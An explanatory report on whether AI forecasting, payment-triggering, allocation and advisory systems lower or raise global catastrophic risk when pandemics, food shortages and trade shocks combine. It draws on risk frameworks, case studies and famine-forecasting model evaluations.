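# Whether AI-based decision systems reduce or amplify catastrophic risk during compound global crises

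## What is a compound global crisis, and what is an AI-based decision system?

A compound crisis is two or more shocks that overlap in time and do more harm together than they would separately. It is global when the harm spreads through systems that most of humanity depends on, such as the food trade, finance, transport and public health. A pandemic that arrives while harvests are failing, for example, would be a compound global crisis.

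Governments and aid agencies already use artificial intelligence (AI) in emergencies of ordinary size. They use it to forecast floods and to release money to families in the floods' path, and the United Arab Emirates uses it to advise its cabinet. Some writers would have automated systems coordinate the response to a worldwide emergency. Such systems might stop a crisis while it is still small, but they might also give it a new way to spread, or leave people less able to cope once the software fails. Few studies test AI in a global catastrophe, so most of the evidence comes from smaller crises, simulations and theory.

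### From compound crisis to global catastrophe

Pakistan's 2022 floods were a compound crisis on a national scale. In March, a heatwave took temperatures above 50 °C in some regions. The heat left the soil less able to absorb water and melted glaciers into rivers that were already high. The monsoon then brought nearly twice the normal rain in July and August, and about a third of the country flooded. The floods affected more than 33 million people and caused losses of over 30 billion dollars. PreventionWeb's *Compound risk*, a reference page of the UN's disaster-reduction office, gives this account and also reports that more than 70 per cent of European floods coincide with another hazard, such as a windstorm or a drought, and that these compound floods cost on average 2.8 times as much as floods alone. Part of that difference may arise because the biggest storms bring several hazards with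 them, so the 2.8 figure may overstate how much the interaction between hazards adds to the losses.

The shocks in a compound crisis can be of different kinds. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes the deadliest accident in aviation history, which followed a terrorist attack on a different airport. Diverted flights crowded the second airport so badly that controllers could not keep taxiing planes apart from planes taking off, and two planes collided on the runway. The attack had disabled the defence against a collision. One disaster can also use up the money needed to respond to the next. In November 2026 the UN launched an insurance programme worth up to 40 million dollars for occasions when several disasters threaten at once and strain its funds, according to allAfrica's *UN Launches Insurance Safety Net to Help Protect Families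 Before Disasters Strike* (2026).

The broader term "polycrisis" refers to crises in several global systems that are causally entangled and worsen humanity's prospects. Two hazards in one river basin can be a compound crisis, but a polycrisis requires crises in whole systems, such as the grain trade and the energy market, that make one another worse. Neither definition includes a minimum number of deaths.

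*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale. It uses the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today, as a rough benchmark rather than a strict threshold. The term includes the risks of human extinction and of a worldwide collapse of societies.

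A global catastrophe differs from a severe regional disaster in more than size. When a disaster strikes one region, other countries still have harvests, working ports and governments, and they can send what the region lacks. In a global catastrophe, too few countries may be able to help, or none, and recovery itself comes into doubt. This matters for judging AI systems, because one that has done well in a Pakistani or Nigerian flood did so while the rest of the world was functioning.

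Resilience has two meanings. The broad one is a system's capacity to absorb a shock and reorganise while still doing its essential work. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors usually mean something narrower, humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe and survive in the long run. A hospital can be resilient in the broad sense during a flood that has no bearing on humanity's ability to recover from a global catastrophe.

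### How a shock becomes a catastrophe

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the damage from a global catastrophe depends just as much on how the world responds as on what triggers it. Early writing on the subject tended to equate a risk with its trigger, for example by treating asteroid risk as the study of asteroids. Arnscheidt and colleagues instead divide the problem into hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk.

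A hazard is the event or process that sets off the harm. Some hazards, such as asteroids, are natural, but people create many of the worst ones, including climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, on the authors' list, advanced AI. A system's vulnerability determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard will cause. The authors think vulnerability is growing because the world is becoming more tightly connected, less diverse and more reliant on technology that no single person fully understands. They expect the spread of AI in farming to deepen this reliance.

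Amplification is the process by which a shock causes a catastrophe much larger than its direct damage. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, it cost the world billions of dollars in trade. People's reactions can also amplify a shock. For example, governments that restrict food exports during a price shock usually push prices up further. An AI system could reduce this amplification by showing ministers early that an export ban will raise prices further, or increase it by recommending the same ban to all of them at the same time.

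Connections within a system reduce the damage from small shocks but also spread large failures. Arnscheidt and colleagues explain this with a borrowed thought experiment in which a hundred ladders lean against a wall, tied together. Each ladder is much less likely to fall than if it were untied, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarly, trade lets a country with a poor harvest buy from its neighbours, but a large enough failure spreads through the same links. A system is protected against such failures by response diversity, which means having many different ways of reacting so that one mistake does not defeat them all.

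The fourth part, latent risk, is risk that people create now but that becomes active only in some later state of the world. The paper's example is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The scheme may well lower the danger from warming while the spraying continues, but if a war or an economic collapse stopped it, temperatures would rise very quickly. (Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors use the term differently, for a widespread activity whose harm nobody has yet noticed, as happened with asbestos.) An emergency AI system could carry latent risk of the first kind if it ran a country's food distribution well for fifteen years while the officials who could do the job by telephone and paper ledger retired. No accident report would mention the change, because nothing would have gone wrong, and the risk would become active only when the data centre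 lost power.

This way of sorting causes is not meant as a complete causal model. It does imply a risk in building systems to manage crises, because such a system becomes part of the complexity people build it to govern and may make things worse.

### Three layers of defence, and a test

We need a way to weigh an AI system's good effects against its bad ones to judge whether it makes things worse overall. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues provide one by describing three layers of defence between an ordinary danger and the end of humanity. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps one that has started from reaching global scale. Resilience, in the narrow sense, keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making long-term recovery impossible.

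A danger must get past all three, so the probability of extinction from it is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has started, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe causes extinction. Because g and e are conditional probabilities, the equation holds by definition even when the layers are not independent, as they plainly are not in a compound crisis. According to the paper, two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone.

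Because the final risk is a product, the effect of reducing any factor depends on the proportion by which it falls, not the absolute change. Cutting g from 80 to 40 per cent lowers the final risk as much as cutting e from 2 to 1 per cent, since each halves the product. A measure can also lower the risk at one layer and raise it at the next. For example, traffic restrictions in a pandemic slow the disease but might also slow the research that would have made it survivable.

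In an invented example, a group of countries adopts an AI system to direct food and medicine in emergencies. It moves supplies so quickly that a catastrophe is half as likely to become global. Because the system works so well, the countries close their local grain stores and let their own relief staff go. If a catastrophe does become global, survivors have much less to fall back on, and the chance of extinction at that stage triples.

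| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe starts (c) | 10% | 10% |
| It becomes global, given that it started (g) | 20% | 10% |
| It causes extinction, given that it became global (e) | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of a global catastrophe (c × g) | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of extinction (c × g × e) | 0.02% | 0.03% |

One half times three is one and a half, so the total risk of extinction rises by half, whatever the starting figures.

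To test whether a system reduces or amplifies the risk, we can estimate the factor by which it changes each of the three terms and multiply those factors. The system reduces the risk if the product is below one and amplifies it if the product is above one. Amplifying risk here means raising the final probability by any route, which is broader than the amplification of a single shock that Arnscheidt and colleagues describe.

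In the table, the same system halves the chance of a global catastrophe but raises the chance of extinction, so anyone who claims that AI reduces catastrophic risk has to specify which outcome they mean. Nobody can look up the numbers, because humanity has never gone extinct and the second and third terms are matters of judgement for every danger on the list. But evidence can often establish whether a system raises or lowers a term, and sometimes whether the effect is large or small.

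Ordinary disaster statistics are a poor guide to total risk. In another invented case, disasters kill 100,000 people in a normal year, and an AI system cuts that to 50,000. The same system raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. It saves 50,000 lives in a normal year but adds an expected 800,000 deaths a year, sixteen times as many. There is still about a 96 per cent chance that twenty years would pass without the catastrophe, and the system would then look like a success in the records. The tied ladders example gives a reason to expect fewer ordinary losses alongside a higher chance of catastrophe, since an arrangement that steadies a system against small shocks can bring the whole system down in a large one.

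### Five kinds of AI-based decision system

An AI-based decision system is software that uses machine learning or a language model to make forecasts or recommendations, allocate resources, or take actions as part of an institution's decision-making. Machine-learning software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Many of the systems aid agencies use are built for one job, such as predicting river levels. Others use general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

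The five kinds below are ordered by how much the software decides, from least to most, and not by how dangerous they are. A wrong forecast that every ministry relies on could do more harm than an autonomous program in one licensing office, because systems that share a flaw can fail together.

**Forecasting** systems, which include famine-warning models, estimate what will happen, and people decide what to do about it. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) reports that Google predicts river floods up to seven days ahead, urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead and cyclones up to 15 days ahead. These are the company's own figures, and they show how early the forecasts come, not how often they are right. In August 2026 the Philippine government released a billion pesos, about 16 million dollars, for the AI flood forecasts of Project NOAH at the University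 of the Philippines (Xinhua, *Philippine government boosts AI flood forecasting with 1-bln-peso funding*, 2026).

A forecast protects people only if it leads to action. Floods in Nepal on 26 August 2026 killed 987 people and left 3,916 missing, according to PreventionWeb's *During Nepal floods, decentralized, community-based warning saved lives* (2026). The national hydrology department can forecast a flood but has no authority to order an evacuation, and no law requires one when a flood is forecast. Official text messages arrived late and only in Nepali, while informal warnings from neighbours got people out. A better forecasting model would have changed little, because the failure came between the forecast and the response.

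**Triggering agreed payments.** Anticipatory action is meant to close that gap. Agencies agree on aid in advance and release it when a forecast crosses a set threshold. At the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), officials approve projects beforehand, and an automated process allocates money to them when the forecast reaches the trigger. People have already chosen the threshold, the amount and the purpose, so the software determines only when the money is allocated.

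Nigeria's government and its aid partners have a scheme of this kind for floods on the Benue River. On 8 September 2025 it released 7 million dollars, and within 72 hours more than 83,500 people had received cash, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025). The scheme's thresholds draw on the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which relies on a conventional hydrological model, and Google's AI-based Flood Hub. The World Food Programme (WFP) attributes the release to a GloFAS forecast of at least 3,132 cubic metres of water per second at one point on the river, so it should not be credited to AI. AI had a clearer role in another case in the same state, Adamawa. There the International Rescue Committee, an aid charity, built Google's forecast into the rule that released cash to 3,000 households, according to Google's *Advanced Flood Hub features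 for aid organizations and governments*.

Triggered payments are in use in 2026 and are past the pilot stage. The total in the Climate Centre's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* covers all anticipatory action, with or without AI, and agencies were developing another 205 schemes in 71 countries that year. Sometimes the conditions for payment are never met. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) describes eight International Rescue Committee staff who spent six months in Turkana, Kenya, registering 1,300 households and watching for a drought or flood signal. None came, so the charity paid out no cash, but it spent about 112,000 dollars on preparation.

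**Allocating goods.** Some systems help decide who gets what. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly used machine learning on satellite images and mobile-phone records to identify the poorest people for emergency cash. This goes further than a trigger because a family's place on the list depends on the model's estimate of its poverty, so an error directly affects that family. The programme was a pandemic measure, so it is evidence that a government can allocate aid this way in an emergency, but not that the practice is routine in 2026.

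**Advising leaders.** The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* lists its tasks as analysing decisions in real time and offering technical advice. In 2026, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system as holding its board seats. This kind of system is therefore officially in use, but both accounts come from the government and are better evidence of the system's title than of its influence. An adviser without a vote can still have considerable influence over decisions if ministers are tired, short of time and inclined to agree with it.

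Some decision systems act without a person approving each decision. People set the limits, and the software acts within them. Financial firms have used trading algorithms this way for years, though many of these follow fixed rules and involve no machine learning. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use them to illustrate dangers that move too fast for any human response. They cite Johnson and colleagues (2012) on sudden jumps in share prices driven by such algorithms, but also Braun and colleagues (2018), who found that a single large order dominated most of these "mini flash crashes", with no cascade from one program to the next. That finding weakens the example, but the general worry remains that, as automation spreads, more large systems will run with no person in the loop, and a failure may spread before anyone can step in.

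In government this last kind is still mostly a plan. The Emirati cabinet wants to move half of federal services and operations within two years to agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. It has approved a first list of services for citizens, residents and businesses, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Ministers did not say in that announcement which decisions an agent may take without an official's signature, and none of the four categories on the list is disaster response.

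## How can a pandemic and a food shortage combine into a catastrophe?

A pandemic can cause a food shortage even though it doesn't harm crops. Crops need people to weed and harvest them, and most food passes through factories, lorries and ports, which also need workers. Governments that fear a shortage at home may also stop selling food abroad. Even without AI, a pandemic can therefore cut the food supply through both labour and trade, and in each case the first losses can lead to larger ones.

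### When workers stay away

Rice farmers in Liberia work in teams called *kuu*, whose members help on one another's land in return for food or labour. In 2014 Ebola spread fastest while the rice was growing and ripening. Quarantines and restrictions on group work broke up the teams, and many fields went without weeding or fencing. The *FAO/WFP Crop and Food Security Assessment* (Senahoun, Gunjal and colleagues, 2014) estimated that national rice production fell by 12 per cent, and reported falls of up to 25 per cent in the worst-hit districts.

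Both figures are estimates rather than measured yields. The 12 per cent came from a simulation that used the number of Ebola cases to estimate the loss of farm labour, and used that to estimate the loss of rice. It assumed, for example, that losing 10 per cent of the labour would cut the harvest by about 5 per cent, before counting any fertiliser or other supplies that went unused. The 25 per cent came from field interviews during a rapid assessment that was not representative of the country. For the two counties concerned, the simulation gave about 20 per cent.

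*Impact of the West African Ebola Epidemic on Agricultural Production* (de la Fuente, Jacoby and Lawin, 2019) provides firmer evidence, matching burial records to a national household survey in Liberia. In districts where the Ebola death rate was ten times as high, rice yields in the 2015 season were about 6 per cent lower, and teams and hired hands did a smaller share of the planting. Ebola killed only about two in every thousand rural Liberians, so death and illness removed very few workers. The paper attributes most of the disruption to fear of gathering in groups. It compares districts within a single season, so other differences between them could account for part of the gap.

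Liberia's rice production recovered quickly after Ebola. Africanews' *Liberia paddy rice production increases by 11 percent* (2016) gives the next harvest as 295,000 tonnes, close to the 297,000 tonnes that Senahoun and colleagues used as the pre-Ebola level. But in the meantime Liberia, which imports most of its food, needed foreign aid or extra government money to cover a gap that the 2014 assessment put at 90,000 tonnes of cereals. In a global pandemic, the countries that might otherwise fill such a gap could be short of workers too.

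Industrial countries depend on a long chain of workers. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2026) trace that chain through food, water, energy and telecommunications in *Developing Contingency Plans to Protect Vital Sectors in Extreme Pandemics*. The lead author works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes. The paper defines an extreme pandemic as one caused by a virus that is both very deadly and very transmissible. In such a pandemic, people miss work because they are ill, in quarantine, looking after someone or afraid.

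Food processing is an early weak point. Meat plants crowd workers together, and the noise makes them shout, which spreads the virus more. At the worst point of COVID-19, US meat processing fell by 40 per cent. Power companies are also vulnerable because they depend on a few control-room operators who work close together. One infection can put a whole shift into quarantine, so without a plan a company could run out of operators within weeks. A third of US water utilities had staff shortages that affected their operations during COVID-19.

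If water or power then fails, people can no longer wash their hands properly or stay at home, so infections rise, more workers stay away and more services fail. Telephone and data networks also need power, and if they go down, people who had been working safely from home no longer can. There is some evidence that losing services increases infections. According to one estimate that Mulhall and colleagues cite, a full US ban on cutting off households' utilities could have reduced COVID-19 infections by 9 per cent and deaths by 15 per cent. That estimate concerns homes that lost service one by one, and the failure of a city's water supply could have a very different effect.

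Such a loop dies out if *k*, the number of further absences that each absence causes, is below 1. If the virus directly keeps 10 per cent of workers at home, total absence settles at 10/(1 − *k*) per cent, which is 12.5 per cent when *k* is 0.2 and 50 per cent when *k* is 0.8. If *k* is 1 or above, absence keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. These values are invented, and a real *k* would change during the crisis, because the first absences use up spare staff and do little harm, whereas a later one may remove the last person who knows how to run the pumps.

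### Too few respirators

Protecting workers from infection would keep *k* down, so Mulhall and colleagues examined whether the United States has enough respirators to do this. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which gives each uncertain input a range instead of a single value and repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a spread of results. For example, they put the number of vital workers at between 25 and 82 per cent of the country's 55 million essential workers. Vital workers are the minimum workforce that society needs for basic functioning and that probably can't work from home.

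The simulation covers the first three months of a pandemic, before factories could greatly increase production. It assumes that ordinary disposable masks would fail to protect most of these workers, who would need reusable rubber respirators or powered ones. The estimates below come from the paper's 2025 text. The April 2026 abstract has the same conclusion but no numbers.

| Respirators in the United States | Central estimate | 90% interval |
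|---|---|---|
| Needed by all vital workers | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| In national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| In those stockpiles plus shops, manufacturers and private workplaces | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |
| Needed to keep respirator production going | 270,000 | 110,000–660,000 |
| In national stockpiles alone | 440,000 | 210,000–670,000 |

The highest supply estimate, 12 million, is below the lowest estimate of need, 16 million, so the finding of a shortage is fairly safe even though several inputs are rough. Manufacturers keep their output confidential, so the supply figures come from market reports, and one of the hospital surveys dates from 2012. The last two rows are more encouraging because the national stockpile could probably protect the people who make and deliver more respirators.

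The study also leaves out much of transport and health care, and it includes interviews with only eight people. The researchers did the calculation only for the United States, though they expect most other countries to face shortages too, because China and the United States make most of the world's respirators. The main limitation is that the study simulates the supply of respirators, not the collapse of services. Its case for a downward spiral combines separate evidence about food, water and power, and nobody has estimated how likely the whole sequence is.

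### When exporters close their borders

Trade can turn a modest shortage into a severe one even if every farm and power station is fully staffed. When the world price of a grain rises, an exporting government may ban exports to keep food at home and hold down the local price. The ban takes grain off the world market, which raises the price further everywhere else and gives other exporters a stronger reason to impose bans too. Importing governments often cut their tariffs at the same time to protect shoppers, which keeps demand up as supply shrinks. Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, compare this to a crowd standing up in a stadium, which improves nobody's view and blocks the view of anyone still seated.

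The size of the effect depends on how much of a change in the world price governments pass on to their domestic markets. After a bad harvest, people somewhere have to eat less, and they do so only when domestic prices rise. Suppose domestic prices must rise by 10 per cent to bring consumption into line with the harvest. If every government passes on half of any change in the world price, the world price has to rise by 20 per cent. If governments pass on a fraction θ, the price shock is 1/θ times as large as it would be with open borders, so a fraction of 0.15 would make it nearly seven times as large. Martin and Anderson give one half as a typical short-run figure for staples such as rice and wheat since 1985.

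Between 2005 and 2008 the world price of rice rose by 127 per cent and that of wheat by 114 per cent. Martin and Anderson attribute about 45 per cent of the rise in rice prices and 30 per cent of the rise in wheat prices to changes in trade barriers. These shares include the effect of importers' tariff cuts as well as export bans, so the bans alone caused less. Their deliberately simple calculation assumes that farmers had no time to grow more and that consumers in every country respond to prices in the same way. Anderson, Ivanic and Martin (2013), in *Food Price Spikes, Price Insulation, and Poverty*, also found a substantial effect, for maize and oilseeds as well as rice and wheat.

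Some countries did protect themselves. Domestic wheat prices rose much less in Asia than elsewhere, which means Asian governments had pushed part of the instability onto the rest of the world. Rice is the crop most exposed to this behaviour. *International crop trade networks* (2019), which reconstructs trade in four crops among 176 countries, found rice especially prone to cascades of export restrictions.

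COVID-19 could have set off another such cascade. In March 2020 Vietnam stopped signing new rice export contracts, and Kazakhstan restricted its exports of wheat flour. But world grain stocks were large and oil was cheap, and both governments lifted their restrictions within a few months. The initial shock was much bigger in 2022, when Russia's invasion closed Ukraine's Black Sea ports. Indonesia banned palm oil exports for several weeks that spring, and India banned wheat exports in May. Wheat prices jumped in March and were back near their pre-invasion level by late summer. The effect of the restrictions is harder to isolate in 2022, because the war was also keeping grain off the market.

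In all three episodes, the world still had roughly its usual amount of food. A trade shock on top of a collapse in harvests would be worse, but there is no modern case from which to estimate how much worse.

### Food trade after a global catastrophe

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a network model to estimate how two disasters would affect trade in wheat, rice, maize and soya beans. Each country is a point in the network, and each trade flow is a link. In the first disaster, the world loses the industry that makes fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. An extreme pandemic could cause this if enough people were unable or unwilling to work. In the second, soot from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan blocks sunlight and cools the planet.

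Most countries would lose 25 to 50 per cent of their food imports after a loss of industry, and 50 to 100 per cent after cooling. The two disasters have a similar effect on the typical country's wheat yield, so the difference comes mainly from where the losses fall. Cooling does the most damage at high latitudes, including in the United States, Canada and Russia, which grow much of the world's export wheat. Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left. The loss of industry spreads the damage more evenly. Farms that use little fertiliser cope best with it, but most of them export little.

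The relevant range for a pandemic, 25 to 50 per cent, describes an extreme case. It assumes that production of farm supplies has stopped worldwide and that existing stocks have run out, which would happen only after the first year. A pandemic that closed half the fertiliser plants for three months would do far less harm.

The model also simplifies exports by assuming that they fall in proportion to a country's yield. For example, if a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 80 and exports 20, a 30 per cent loss leaves it with 70 tonnes, and the model assumes it still exports 14. But 70 tonnes is already 10 short of what its own people eat, so its government would be under great pressure to export nothing. The estimates therefore leave out the export restrictions that did so much to raise prices in 2007–08. They also leave out grain reserves and new trading partners, which would reduce the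 shortages. The model can't show which of these omissions matters more.

Like the ladders tied together, the same network withstands small losses but can break down under large ones. When Jehn and colleagues removed countries at random, it weakened slowly, but when they removed the biggest exporters first, it broke down after losing 10 to 20 per cent of them.

*The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) found that global harvests rarely fell by more than 5 per cent between 1961 and 2023, although a typical country lost about 30 per cent of its crop in its worst year, usually to drought. The trade paper quotes an estimate of an 80 per cent chance that global yields will drop by 10 per cent or more at some point this century, as several major farming regions fail together. A drop that large would be well outside the experience of the past sixty years, so the estimate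 can't rest on the record alone. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) also calls an abrupt and unprecedented food shock this century a serious possibility. Much of this research comes from ALLFED and shares several authors, so agreement among the papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

### Several shocks and one set of institutions

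Overlapping shocks also do harm by drawing on the same people and money. A hypothetical relief agency with 100 logistics staff could handle either a flood or an epidemic if each needed 60 of them, but if both arrived together it would be 20 short. Some people would then get no help, even though neither disaster was larger than before.

An epidemic and a food shortage combined on a small scale in Liberia during the Ebola outbreak. Health workers moved to Ebola treatment, and communities reported that malaria and other illnesses went untreated. Export earnings fell just as the country needed to buy more rice abroad. The national household survey stopped in August 2014, so the government lost information about hunger while hunger was rising. Arrangements for sharing resources can also fail when every member needs help at once. American water utilities, for example, have a network for lending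 one another staff in an emergency, but none could spare any if a pandemic left them all short-staffed in the same month.

Several such pressures are acting together in 2026. War in the Middle East has pushed up the price of energy and fertiliser. Manufacturers make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, so expensive gas can lead farmers to use less fertiliser and harvest less several months later. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, tends to bring drought to parts of southern Africa and of South and Southeast Asia. Aid budgets are also shrinking while two famines are under way. Higher fuel and grain prices mean that each dollar of aid buys less food, and relief agencies must split what they have between the famines. The UN's new insurance for simultaneous disasters is meant for such situations, but its funds are small compared with the cost of even one large famine.

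The crisis is still regional, because most exporting countries have food to sell and their power and water workers are still working. The most obvious way for it to spread is through trade. India, the world's largest rice exporter, banned exports of non-basmati white rice in 2023 as another El Niño threatened the monsoon.

### Why food systems held during COVID-19

COVID-19 strained both chains, but food systems mostly kept working. US farm production fell by only 2.6 per cent in 2020, with a labour shortage of 1.9 per cent, and meat plants recovered from their 40 per cent drop. Water utilities maintained supply despite staff shortages. In the earlier arithmetic, *k* stayed well below one.

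*Spatiotemporal characteristics of agricultural food import shocks* (2023) reports that the share of people who were undernourished rose from 8.4 to 9.9 per cent in 2020, after five stable years. The world had not run short of grain, so lost income is a likelier explanation than lost harvests. Even when food production holds up, many more people can go hungry because they cannot afford to buy food.

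For a collapse, the virus would have to be much deadlier to people of working age and harder to keep out. Mulhall and colleagues have in mind a virus closer to measles, which is about five times as transmissible as COVID-19. Workers in food, water and power would have to be absent at the same time, and long enough for trained replacements to run out. The shortage would become global only if the main exporters also lost their harvests or closed their borders together, with little grain in reserve.

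The biggest uncertainty is how people would behave. If fear of a disease that killed two in a thousand rural Liberians could disrupt a rice harvest, fear of one that killed two in a hundred might leave power stations without workers. But people also adapt. Liberian farmers were cautiously using *kuu* teams again by the 2014 harvest. During COVID-19, some American power and water workers lived on site for a month at a time to keep services running. Governments could also offer very high pay or send in soldiers. The ALLFED study does not model these responses, so it can identify weak points but can't establish that the whole system would fail.

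### Where a decision changes the outcome

Some of the most useful decisions come years before a pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that federal agencies, and organisations that receive federal preparedness money, keep at least one reusable respirator for each critical employee. Mulhall and colleagues assume the simpler kind costs 25 to 50 dollars, so buying one for each of the 27 million vital workers in their central estimate would cost roughly 0.7 to 1.4 billion dollars.

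Without those reserves, the order in which officials hand out respirators matters a great deal. The national stockpile would cover less than 2 per cent of what all vital workers need, but it could keep respirator factories open. Most respirators are in private workplaces. Some of these workplaces could close for three months without endangering anyone, but someone has to find their respirators and move them to vital workers. Managers can double the labour available at the peak of an epidemic by sharing out tasks among existing employees instead of bringing in new ones who may be infected. Housing workers on site can also protect them if the housing is good, but migrant farm workers in crowded quarters caught COVID-19 at higher rates.

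A decision that helps with one part of the crisis can make another part worse. Liberia's quarantines were meant to slow Ebola, but they also kept people from weeding their rice. Officials considering both problems could have let small, fixed teams keep working. Banning utility disconnections involves less conflict because it both slows infection and protects the workforce, although someone has to cover the unpaid bills.

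The first few bans on food exports matter most, because each one raises the world price and gives the next government a stronger reason to follow. A minister can decide on a ban in a day, and World Trade Organization rules place no effective limit on it. It is uncertain whether better forecasts would persuade ministers to wait, since a ban can look sensible to the government that imposes it. Importing countries can cut tariffs, which pushes the world price up further, or give cash to poor families, which helps them buy food without subsidising everyone else's consumption.

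If power and water fail anyway, local officials will have to decide how to divide the remaining fuel among food deliveries, water tankers and the generators at respirator factories. Mulhall and colleagues found little guidance on how to make that choice, or on which water treatment methods would work on a large scale in different places. The telephones may also be down by then, so officials would need a plan they could carry out without them.

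## How well does AI predict food crises and epidemics, and do the warnings lead to action?

Governments and relief agencies can do more about a food shortage or an epidemic if they learn of it early. AI models forecast which districts will be short of food several months ahead, and how many people will go into hospital with flu or COVID-19 over the next few weeks. These forecasts are fairly accurate in ordinary years but much less accurate for rare or sudden crises. Even after an accurate warning, funding is often small or late.

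### From rain and prices to a probability

Analysts grade hunger on a five-phase scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). Phase 3 is a crisis, phase 4 an emergency and phase 5 a famine. Experts compare the evidence for each district and agree on its phase. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, uses a compatible scale, but its analysts assign phases by working through likely scenarios. A famine forecasting model uses current data to predict which phase the experts will give a district months ahead. Most such models predict whether a district will be in phase 3 or worse, because famine itself is too rare to model.

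*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of these models so far. It uses monthly data for 80 countries from 2007 to 2024, but expert-assigned food insecurity phases are available for only 49 of those countries from the IPC and 28 from FEWS NET.

Each row of the dataset describes one district in one month and records 83 possible drivers of hunger, including rainfall, soil moisture, food prices, armed clashes, the number of displaced people and the share of households that are cutting portions or borrowing food. For training, the researchers pair each row with the district's later status, so that the model can learn which conditions tend to come three, six or nine months before a crisis. They prepare some inputs first. For example, they average rainfall over the past year but give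 more weight to recent weeks and to the growing season, since a dry spell when nothing is growing does little harm.

The model they analyse most closely is a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether food prices are far above their seasonal norm, and each path through the questions ends in a number that raises or lowers the estimated risk. Training adds one tree at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. To make a forecast, the model adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total into a probability. The estimated risk climbs steeply once food prices are more than 1.5 standard deviations above the seasonal norm, or once conflict has displaced more than about 1.4 million people in the country.

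A second model, TabPFN, got the best scores. Its developers had already trained it on a huge number of artificial tables, so it needs no lengthy training on hunger data. It takes the past rows and the new row together as input and produces a probability directly.

An agency still has to decide whether the probability of a crisis is high enough to act on. Suppose early aid costs *C* and avoids losses of *L* if the crisis comes. On average, the aid is worth sending when the probability *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, if the aid costs 1 million dollars and avoids 3 million in losses, the agency should act once the probability passes one third.

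### How much better than a naive forecast?

To imitate real use, Machefer and colleagues trained each model only on earlier data and tested it on a later four-month period, then moved forward in time and repeated the process. Their main score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of crises that had an alarm.

Suppose 20 out of 100 districts are heading for a crisis. With a high alarm threshold, a model might flag 15 districts and be right about 12, for a precision of 80 per cent (12 of 15) and a recall of 60 per cent (12 of 20). With a lower threshold, it might flag 36 and be right about 18, so precision falls to 50 per cent and recall rises to 90 per cent. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold produces a curve, and the area under it is roughly the model's average precision. A perfect model scores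 1. Districts flagged at random would be heading for a crisis 20 per cent of the time on average, so the no-skill score is 0.20, the 20 per cent crisis rate written as a decimal.

Many districts are always or never in crisis, which makes them easy to predict. In districts whose status changed at some point, TabPFN scored 0.87 when predicting IPC phases three months ahead, compared with a no-skill value of 0.53. For FEWS NET phases, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.39. It did about as well at six and nine months.

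Machefer and colleagues also compared the models with a stronger baseline than random guessing, a naive forecast that repeats each district's last known status. Because that forecast gives no probabilities to rank, the fairest comparison uses yes-or-no predictions. In the districts that changed status, TabPFN was right 78 per cent of the time for IPC phases and the naive forecast 74 per cent. On the F1 score, which balances precision and recall, TabPFN scored 0.79 against the naive forecast's 0.74 for IPC phases, but 0.72 against 0.74 for FEWS NET phases. These gaps are smaller than the typical variation between test periods.

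The score of 0.87 therefore overstates how much the model helps an agency that already knows each district's latest phase. The main benefit is that the agency can use the model's probabilities to rank districts and choose its own threshold for acting. TabPFN's probabilities had significantly smaller errors than the naive forecast under both classifications, although the error measure favours probabilities over yes-or-no forecasts.

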